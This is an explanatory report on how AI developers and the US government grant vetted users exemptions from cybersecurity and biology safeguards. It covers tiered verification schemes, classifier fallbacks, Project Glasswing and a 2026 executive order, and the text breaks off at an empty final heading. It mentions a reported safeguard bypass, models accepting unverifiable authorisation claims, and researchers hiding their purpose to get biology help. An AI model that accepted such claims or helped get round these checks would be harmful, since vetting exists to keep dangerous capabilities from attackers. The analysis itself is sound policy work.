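# Credentialed exemptions from AI capability restrictions and who should grant them

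## What is a credentialed exemption, and why do AI developers offer one?

A credentialed exemption is permission for a vetted person or organisation to use an AI capability that the developer blocks for ordinary users. The most important blocks are in cybersecurity and biology, where the strongest AI models can help professionals with legitimate work but could also help attackers do serious harm. Anthropic, which develops Claude, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, both run exemption schemes for security work, and Anthropic runs another for the life sciences. Since June 2026, the US government has also helped decide who gets some of this access.

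AppSec Santa (2026), a one-person newsletter on software security, describes applying for an exemption in May 2026. Its analyst was studying a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself, which had hijacked a tool published by the password manager Bitwarden. The worm searched infected computers for login tokens belonging to AI coding assistants, including Anthropic's Claude Code. The analyst asked Claude Code to explain the script that the worm runs at installation. Claude Code refused, citing Anthropic's usage policy, and the refusal linked to an application form for the company's Cyber Verification Program. The analyst applied at noon, describing the newsletter as a public research practice and citing published work on the worm, and received approval at 3:27 p.m. Claude Code then gave a full technical answer to the same question.

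### The four parts of an exemption

It helps to take an exemption apart, because a scheme can get one part right and another badly wrong.

- The restricted capability is whatever the model will not do for ordinary users. In the worm case it was a band of security work that defenders and attackers both do. Ransomware development and tools for mass data theft stayed off limits even after approval.
- The eligible class is the group the exemption is meant for, here people who defend computer systems.
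- The proof of membership is the evidence an applicant offers. The analyst offered a named practice and a public record of research.
- The granter is whoever decides. In May that was Anthropic alone.

Each of these can change without the others. In October 2026, Anthropic reorganised the scheme into three access tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) places malware analysis in the lowest tier, which both individuals and organisations can apply for, and requires individuals to show a government-issued photo ID. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government, so who grants the exemption now also depends on what the applicant wants to do.

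### Why developers look at the user

Cybersecurity and much of biology are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or skill can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. An attacker looking for a way into a company's systems scans the same code that the company scans to find and fix vulnerabilities. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report how they did it, follow much the same steps as a criminal would. Anthropic distinguishes legitimate from harmful work by asking "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?", which are facts about the person making the request rather than the request itself.

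Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from work isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic also tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a harmless virus's outer shell. Gene therapy uses such viruses to carry treatments into the body, but the same predictive skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

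The AppSec Santa analyst thought a developer could not work out a user's intent by reading the request more closely, because a request to trace how a worm steals tokens looks identical whether the user is writing a detection rule or the next worm. Users can explain why they are asking, but a lie is as easy to type as the truth, so a developer with only the conversation as evidence can hardly tell a fluent liar from an honest professional. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1, one of its most capable models, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, a less capable one.

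Splitting a project into separate requests makes it harder to judge any one of them from its text. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, some life-science researchers concealed their location and the purpose of their work, and a single biology request can look legitimate while contributing to a dangerous larger project. The case is a good argument against relying on text, but it also shows the risk of relying on identity, since one of these researchers reached Claude through US-based virtual infrastructure with an automatically generated account. People who hide their purpose will also hide who they are if they can, so checking the user helps only to the extent that the proof is hard to fake.

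Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, and in the two at the ends, the content of a request largely determines whether it is allowed. Anthropic prohibits ransomware, data-wiping programs and sabotage of physical infrastructure because attackers gain far more from them than defenders do. It intends to allow debugging, installing patches and reading system logs. The two categories in between are "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability), and "low-risk dual use", such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Exemptions mostly apply to the high-risk category, which Anthropic said it expected to block on its general model until it could better limit access to "known good actors".

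The boundaries between the four categories are not always clear. The worm analyst was reverse-engineering malware, which Anthropic lists as a benign use for its Fable 5 model. Yet on the help page for its verification scheme, Anthropic warns that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and tells professionals whose work is blocked to apply. So someone may need an exemption for work that the developer never meant to forbid.

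A developer could avoid the work of vetting people by opening the capability to everyone or to no one. Opening it to everyone looks reckless given Anthropic's own results. Its *System Card* (2026) describes an exercise in which six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The sample was tiny and the task was beneficial, but a tool that makes up for missing expertise will do so for a malicious team too.

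Closing a capability to everyone loses its benefits and also loses the developer customers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its safety interventions. Developers may also have a legal motive. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the verification scheme to the know-your-customer checks that US law requires of banks, and wonders whether its purpose is safety or protection against lawsuits when a criminal uses the model. Helton leaves the question open, and either motive would produce much the same scheme.

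### How a block works in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June 2026. Its main safeguards are classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that read requests and answers and flag the risky ones. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes what app users see.

1. The user sends a request, and the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. A document that the user has merely attached can therefore set off a block.
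2. If a classifier flags the request, Fable 5 does not answer it. The flagged topics are offensive cybersecurity, a large part of professional biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier AI.
3. The system runs the same request on a weaker model. Cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Claude Opus 5.
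4. A notice tells the user that the model has switched, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
5. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the original request is still part of the conversation and can trigger the classifier again.

Users can turn off the automatic switch, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Developers who call the model from their own programs get no substitute answer unless they set one up. By default, they receive a refusal labelled with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that benign security work and beneficial life-science work can trigger these refusals.

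The weaker model has its own safeguards and may also refuse. The checks also take the user into account. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company is working "a range of account trust signals" into them for Opus 5. Some sorting of users therefore happens before anyone applies for an exemption.

An exempted user gets the same model with fewer of these checks. Anthropic released this version on the same day as Fable 5, under the name Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted partners. The two have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine what it can do. Anthropic lifts the safeguards separately for each field, so the security partners got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity blocks, while the company planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology blocks but with the cybersecurity blocks. Anthropic's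 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again presents one underlying model in two forms, and organisations apply for the less restricted one through the verification schemes.

### What the blocks cost

At launch, Anthropic reported that safeguards triggered in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average. That share is small for most users, but the security firm CovertSwarm wrote in *Claude Fable 5* that for anyone running security work, "that 5% is the job." If four in every hundred sessions were security or biology work, Anthropic could block all of them and still report a figure under 5%.

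Anthropic knew that many of the requests it blocked would be harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably benign requests that the classifiers block anyway so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When the model returned on 1 July after a suspension, it had a new classifier that closed a reported bypass but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In April, Helton had asked Claude Code, running on an earlier model, to look for interesting patterns in the settings for Git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. That request was also blocked, and approval took a few days.

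Biology was restricted more heavily. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported that biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model had dropped by about 85% in its testing. People asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework benefited most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and the company conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Professionals in these fields may have the most to gain from access, since Anthropic's own protein designers reported that the unrestricted model sped up parts of their drug design work about tenfold.

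The improvement for cybersecurity came later and was smaller. Axios reported on 1 September that some users could see roughly 60% fewer interventions per session. The two fields may still differ, judging by Anthropic's billing rules. The company charges for biology requests that it blocks before any answer begins, on the grounds that biology has one of the lowest false positive rates, but it does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point.

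All of these figures come from Anthropic, and they count how often a safeguard stepped in, not how often it was wrong to. An 85% cut in fallbacks is a large improvement if most of them were mistakes, but the figure doesn't show how many were. Benchmark scores give a rough second measure, since Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, so the safeguards lowered the score by about five points on a test that is not mainly about security. On a scientific research test, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 75.3% and 74.6% for the newer pair, almost no difference.

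Better classifiers will shrink the safety margin, so fewer people will need an exemption only because a crude filter blocked them. But better classifiers will do little for penetration testers and virologists, whose requests are the same ones a malicious user would send. As of November 2026, Fable 5.2 still sends many cybersecurity and biology queries to weaker models, and Anthropic directs affected teams to its two verification schemes.

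### What an exemption is not

Early access to an unreleased model differs from an exemption, though the two are easy to confuse, partly because the same organisations have had both. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of security partners under the name Project Glasswing. This was early access, because the public had no version of that model. In June the partners could move to Mythos 5. Anyone could use its counterpart, Fable 5, so from then on the partners' advantage was an exemption. Early access ends when the model is released, but an exemption lasts as long as the block does, which could be years, so the choice of who holds one matters for longer.

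A discount lowers the price a customer pays to use a model, and a bonus raises how much they can use it. When Anthropic gave some subscribers extra Fable usage after the launch of version 5.2, the model still refused the same things as before.

An age check is closer to a credentialed exemption, because it also lifts a block for people who prove something about themselves. But it depends on a single fact that most adults can prove, and nobody has to judge the applicant's work. Someone reviewing a testing firm's application to write exploits must decide whether the firm is genuine and its stated purpose believable. That judgment leaves room for political favouritism and for capture, meaning control of the scheme by those it should regulate or by those who profit from keeping others out.

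Other institutions have long had to make this kind of judgment. Under press licensing, governments decided who could publish at all. Journalist's privilege (the right of reporters to protect their sources) made courts and legislators define who counts as a journalist, and press passes let officials control access for people who may criticise them. The vetting of people who handle dangerous pathogens and toxins is closer in subject, because those materials can also be used for good or harm, and the authorities check the person rather than the material.

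## How do AI developers decide who gets fewer restrictions?

AI developers have granted exemptions both to applicants who meet published requirements and to partners they select themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both moved towards applications during 2026, and an individual with a passport can now get a basic cybersecurity exemption within days. Both companies still rely heavily on their own judgment when granting the most permissive access.

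### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

When the AppSec Santa analyst applied in May, the programme had a single level of access. Anthropic introduced the three tiers on 6 October 2026 and added its Mythos models to the programme at the same time. Every tier relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards.

An application goes through these steps:

1. The applicant signs in to Anthropic's verification portal and chooses to verify as an individual or as a business. An organisation sends one application, through an owner or administrator of its account.
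2. The applicant shows a physical passport, driving licence or similar document. Anthropic does not accept photocopies and may ask for a live selfie. A business also gives its legal name, address and registration number.
3. The applicant describes the security work. Organisations also attest that they protect the accounts that will have access, for example by replacing API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach the model) every seven days.
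4. Applicants for the two higher tiers add evidence about their testing team and its authority to test.
5. Anthropic approves, refuses or asks for more. An organisation that already qualifies for a lower tier gets that tier while Anthropic reviews the rest.
6. On most business accounts, an administrator then switches the access on for chosen staff.

The middle tier takes its name from red teams, groups that attack an organisation's systems with its permission in order to find weaknesses.

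| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, triaging and validating vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, building exploits and other offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
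| Proof accepted | Identity or business check, description of the work | The same, plus evidence of a qualified testing team or firm | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| User limit | None by default; an individual's access covers one person | 75 | 25 |
| Target decision time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

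Anthropic specifies in unusual detail the evidence it requires for Red Team Access. An established testing firm needs one of the following in its own name: a recent credit for a vulnerability in the public CVE catalogue, the authority to add entries to that catalogue, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident response teams), or an accreditation such as CREST. A smaller firm with none of these must have registered at least a year ago, publish information about its services, have at least two testers with recognised certificates, and document client work from the past twelve months. A company's in-house team must show that its testers are competent and that the company takes security seriously, for instance with an independent audit report or a bug bounty scheme (a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for a year.

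Most of this evidence rests on someone else's earlier judgment. Anthropic prefers links to registries and certificate directories that it can check for itself, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This makes lying harder and leaves a reviewer less room to favour a friend, because a firm is either listed or it isn't. But it also makes gatekeepers of the bodies that run the directories. Anthropic keeps some discretion too, since an applicant who fits one of its descriptions isn't guaranteed approval.

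The vetting process also relies on employers. The identity check covers the organisation and the person applying. An administrator can then add colleagues from the team named in the application. For the two higher tiers, the organisation attests that it runs background checks.

Specialized Access, where the US government takes part in every review, is for teams that test things like flight operating systems, power grids and transfers between banks. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access.

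Anthropic's approval covers an organisation's own systems and independent bug bounty research. Penetration testing firms mostly work for clients, so they have to apply again for each service they sell. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. Clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. They may not prompt the model themselves, and Anthropic does not yet take applications for products that would let them.

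No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, or any request with a stated malicious purpose. Participants must let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. The default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Organisations that already had an exemption from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work.

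Applicants rejected by Anthropic can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but the published procedure includes no appeal to anyone else. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. On its face, this condition protects users from being removed for criticising the company, but Anthropic alone decides whether a violation has occurred.

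From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant sign-in and will no longer allow long-lived API keys. Exempted accounts are an obvious target for thieves, so these rules protect both the scheme and the customer.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud services, but their customers still apply to Anthropic for an exemption. Anthropic normally requires human review of automated safety flags, which Amazon's Bedrock service does not support, so most Bedrock customers cannot yet get an exemption.

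### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its scheme as a pilot on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), security researchers who wanted models more permissive than the standard ones could only express interest in an invite-only programme. In April OpenAI announced that it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse less. In August it reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, named after its line of security products.

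OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates the access levels that existed in May. OpenAI asked for a working exploit for a published vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary model declined, but the same model with Trusted Access wrote the exploit and tested it locally, which a defender might do to confirm that a patch works. When asked to run the exploit against a live website, the model with Trusted Access refused, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and tried it on a test server.

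The gap between the levels is large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Blue therefore gives a penetration tester almost no help with the hardest parts of the job, though it may still be useful to defenders, since the test focuses on offensive work.

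Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires applicants to be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, and turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables password sign-in. They must also register a physical security key, a small device that stores a sign-in credential nobody can copy. The identity check begins only after these steps. Someone who later loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

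Organisations apply through the process described in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. They fill in a form, and Persona, an identity verification company, checks that the business is real. OpenAI then runs its own "eligibility and suitability checks" and decides whether to grant Blue, Red or both. An administrator must switch on access for particular staff or projects. The strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs further approval on top of Red.

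Blue has become much less useful with the newest models. As of late November, OpenAI applied its standard safeguards to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for Blue users and lifted them only under Red, so an approved individual who wants fewer refusals must use an older model such as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI has not tied this to a particular risk, but it has been cautious about Astra since the summer. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the company delayed the first Astra model after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing.

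### Are OpenAI's criteria objective?

OpenAI has said more than Anthropic about fairness. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised to "avoid arbitrarily deciding who gets access" by using "clear, objective criteria" such as identity verification, and by automating the process over time. It also said that deciding centrally "who gets to defend themselves" was neither practical nor appropriate. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting models towards verifying users, and contrasted it with Anthropic's approach. The trade publication TechInformed reported that OpenAI's wider cybersecurity plan rejected limiting cyber capabilities to a few selected organisations.

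The route for individuals comes fairly close to the promise. Age, payment plan and possession of a security key are factual criteria, most of which an applicant can check before starting. But passing every step does not guarantee approval. OpenAI also weighs "risk considerations", the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This last factor concerns how useful applicants will be to others, rather than whether they are honest. A school district's only security employee might pass every identity check but protect nobody outside the district. OpenAI does not publish how much weight it gives this factor.

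OpenAI relies more on judgment in deciding who gets Daybreak Red. It may ask organisations about their security capabilities and planned work, but its help pages have no list of accepted credentials like Anthropic's. In August OpenAI said both tiers were open to approved individuals. By November individuals could no longer apply for Red, although OpenAI noted that some might have it "as an exception", which is hard to reconcile with clear criteria. So although Anthropic began with a hand-picked list for Mythos, its published standards for offensive security work are now easier to check than OpenAI's.

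OpenAI has a decent argument for keeping its fraud checks private, because a fraudster who knows exactly how it checks applicants can prepare. That argument is weaker for keeping quiet about which qualifications count, since a forger would still have to get into a public registry.

If an account remains ineligible after verification, OpenAI says its support staff cannot override the decision or describe the checks behind it. At least once, the company found a technical problem in its verification process and removed access from the people affected. It apologised and told them to apply again under the current requirements, but did not promise to restore their access. Automated checks give reviewers less room for favouritism, but they also leave wrongly rejected applicants without a reviewer to appeal to.

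OpenAI's right to withdraw access is also broader than Anthropic's. The terms in OpenAI's *Ζητήστε πρόσβαση στο Trusted Access for Cyber*, a Greek copy of its application form for organisations from August, allow any action that OpenAI considers necessary, "in its sole discretion", to protect its services or its business, including ending access without a refund. This could cover a purely commercial decision, because a threat to OpenAI's business need not involve any misuse by the customer. Customers also agree to pay third parties' claims if someone uses their access in breach of the terms, and the usual limits on their liability don't apply. A bank could probably afford such a claim, but a single stolen login could ruin a three-person firm.

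### Exemptions for biologists

In biology, developers mostly vet institutions. OpenAI's early *Life Science Research Special Access Program* was open only to select institutions that already had a service agreement with the company, and they had to ask their account representative for an application.

OpenAI now has a public form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, for organisations that want to use its general models for biology. OpenAI asks for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, and for assurances that the institution has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. Under the terms, the institution must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can end access at its sole discretion.

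For more advanced work, OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for the life sciences. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. Rosalind Discovery is for everyday tasks such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments, and OpenAI monitors it more strictly. Rosalind Research supports frontier biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of approved organisations can use. Access to Discovery doesn't give an organisation access to Research.

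According to OpenAI's *Request access*, the company judges applicants for GPT-Rosalind on their governance, their security and whether their research has "clear public benefit". Institutions can document their governance and security, but judging public benefit requires OpenAI's staff to assess whether the science is worthwhile as well as whether it is safe. A company working on a minor cosmetic product may do badly on that criterion even if its work is harmless.

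OpenAI has separate arrangements for groups it particularly wants to help. The lead scientist of a laboratory at a US university can apply for the whole lab through an academic plan. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers sponsored access to developers of defences against pandemics and biological attack, and accepts applications from any country. It has also given access to selected partners, including the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development.

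Anthropic set up its Life Sciences Verification Program later and more cautiously. The programme gives approved professionals a Mythos model with relaxed biology safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic was still limiting biologists and chemists to its Opus models while it enrolled the first participants with the US government. Only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it around the start of September. By late November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2, but the product page doesn't list the evidence they will need, so biologists can't judge their chances of approval as penetration testers can.

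Anthropic also told applicants to its rare disease grant programme that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions". This is a sensible way to keep a crude filter from blocking good research. However, the panel choosing which science to fund can then also influence who is exempted from a safety restriction, and the two decisions require different expertise.

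Neither company lets individual biologists apply on their own the way bug hunters can, at least under the terms OpenAI has published. One plausible reason is that universities and drug companies already have safety staff and control who enters their laboratories, so an AI developer can rely on their oversight. More people do serious security work outside any institution, so a similar rule for security would exclude many more of the intended users.

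### Project Glasswing, a list chosen by the company

When Anthropic first released Mythos in April 2026, it chose the users itself. The early partners included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). Google and the chipmaker Nvidia were also among about 50 initial participants (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). An expansion in June added power, water, healthcare and communications companies. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access.

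*Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) notes that members had to meet Anthropic's security criteria. Those criteria concern whether an organisation can keep the model secure, and don't explain why one water company that meets them gets in ahead of another. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it would next prioritise essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software (programs whose code anyone may use and change) and safety testers. That gives outsiders a rough idea of the order, but no standard that a rejected organisation could cite.

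A hand-picked list has advantages when a new capability arrives suddenly. Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to repair important software before attackers got similar models, and a detailed application process takes time to build. A small group is also easier to monitor. A single repair by Apple or Microsoft can protect a vast number of people, so it makes sense to start with such companies, even for someone who dislikes giving large companies special treatment. Tolomia reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. This is good evidence that they used their access well, though it doesn't show that a broader group would have done worse.

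The case for the list gets weaker with time, because members keep their advantage after the urgency passes. Anthropic seems to have accepted part of this argument. In August it announced plans to bring Mythos into the Cyber Verification Program, and by late November it described Mythos 5.2 as available through its verification programmes. Anthropic also said in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it was still expanding Glasswing with the US government, with a focus on critical infrastructure.

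That announcement also described a way to share the benefits without exempting more people. Claude Security, a product for business customers, uses Mythos to scan a company's code and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Customers can't prompt Mythos directly, so they have much less opportunity to ask it for an attack. OpenAI does something similar through large security firms. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, KPMG and NCC Group among the partners that can use its restricted models on behalf of clients without giving those clients access. This works well for a hospital that wants its systems tested, but less well for a small testing firm, which would have to buy help from its larger competitors.

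### Who fits badly

Independent researchers can get Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but both companies reserve their offensive tiers for organisations. This restriction is a poor match for bug hunting, because researchers often have to build a working exploit before anyone believes their report. Defense Access does cover validating vulnerabilities, and it's not obvious where validation ends and exploit development begins.

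A consultant who works alone could register a company and apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access. The company wouldn't qualify through the route for smaller firms, which requires two certified testers, but it could qualify with a recent CVE credit in its name for finding a software vulnerability. The consultant would still have to attest to company-controlled devices, restrictions on outgoing network traffic and, presumably, a background check on themselves.

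Students may be willing to prove who they are but have no professional record to show. Anthropic says Defense Access is for people who regularly do security work, along with open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters and individual researchers. OpenAI's stated rules are more open to students. It does not require a job for Blue, and in April it listed security education as a use it wanted to support. But its minimum age excludes teenagers, and a beginner has little to offer under the ecosystem criterion. In biology, a student at a US university can get access through a supervisor's application, so the student's chances depend on the supervisor.

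People outside the United States face limits unrelated to their conduct. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and its academic plan for GPT-Rosalind covers only US universities. Foreign teams that want Anthropic's Specialized Access must go through a review involving the US government. But Anthropic has extended Glasswing to organisations in more than fifteen countries, and it accepts national identity cards and foreign accreditations such as Britain's CHECK scheme for penetration testers.

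Some people could qualify but won't hand over identity documents. They may distrust the company holding the data, or work under a pseudonym because they investigate criminals. Anthropic wants the name on an applicant's evidence to match the person it is verifying, so someone with ten years of respected research under a pseudonym may not get access. A new employee on an approved company's security team, however, gets it as soon as an administrator adds them to the right workspace.

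## How did the US government come to help choose the users?

The US government began choosing users in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut some of them off and then approved a list of organisations that could regain access. Ten days before that order, President Trump signed a policy under which officials and developers would voluntarily choose early users together. Most of the rules written since then are secret, so parts of this history depend on company statements, court filings and anonymous sources.

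The Trump administration at first wanted little involvement in AI releases. It scrapped Biden-era rules requiring safety reviews of frontier models, the most capable models of their day, according to Semafor. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which could find security flaws extraordinarily fast, changed the administration's attitude in April. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes it as the first model to cause panic, and by early May the White House was considering an executive order.

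### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Its text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the Pentagon) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a system with these parts:

- A classified testing process measures how good AI models are at cybersecurity and sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models reach it.
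- Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
- Developers can work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access, with the aim of promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure.

Under section 3(c), officials can't use section 3 to impose a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models, but they keep any powers they may have under other laws. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A company that officials leave off the list therefore can't sue them for ignoring the order, though it might have a claim under another law.

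The order does not define a trusted partner or provide an application procedure or an appeal. Section 2 comes closest to describing the intended users. In it, Trump told officials to help certain groups get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The groups are government agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". A list of partners built around rural hospitals would be hard to call favouritism, but the order does not require officials to use section 2 when they pick partners under section 3.

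The order is strictly about early access, not exemptions, but the two overlapped almost immediately because whoever approved the users of Mythos 5 was granting exemptions. The order also doesn't explain everything the government now does. Its threshold concerns only cybersecurity, yet Anthropic also worked with the government to enroll the first participants in its life-science scheme.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as a cautious step that stops short of formal licensing. It compares the new category of covered models to international controls on dual-use goods such as lasers and sensors, and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

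### The directive of 12 June

Three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a ban on any foreign national using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

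The directive came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the company had ninety minutes to comply, and the government had never before used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed the complaint to obtain records about the government's AI programmes.

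The government acted after learning of a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, that the bypass was minor, and that recalling models over such findings would halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Most public information about the bypass comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing it down. Anthropic also reported that testers at the Commerce Department's AI centre considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

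The shutdown is an odd argument for identity checks. If Anthropic had known its users' nationalities, it could have cut off foreigners and kept serving Americans. But that would also have made the directive much easier for the government to issue. Shutting off everyone angers customers at home and creates pressure to settle quickly, and cutting off only foreigners would have done much less of both.

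The government eased its restrictions in stages. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, but not everyone who had been using Mythos 5 regained access right away. When Anthropic announced that the controls were gone, it said it was still coordinating with the government to restore access for the rest of its partners in the US and abroad. So officials kept a say over who could use Mythos 5 even after the legal restriction had ended.

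### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI had a new family of models, GPT-5.6, ready for release that month. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, explains that the company had shown the government its plans and, at the government's request, would start with a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". The limit applied to all three models in the family, including the cheapest. Organisations could not sign up independently and needed an OpenAI account representative to take part, which suits a large business customer much better than a rural hospital.

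This was early access, not an exemption, and OpenAI openly complained about it. The company said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", since it kept the best tools from ordinary users, security defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The preview was short, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) dates the general release to 9 July, the day after Axios reported that the administration had approved it.

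Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of users. OpenAI wrote that it had shared its partners' participation with the government, which sounds like the company told officials about a choice it had already made. Semafor reported that the White House had asked for a release limited to "government-approved users".

It's also hard to know how voluntary OpenAI's cooperation was. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic worked as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI said that cooperating was the best route to a broad release within weeks. Both explanations could be true, since a company that had just seen a competitor lose its two best models in an evening would have good reason to think cooperation was the quickest route.

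### Who approves the lists?

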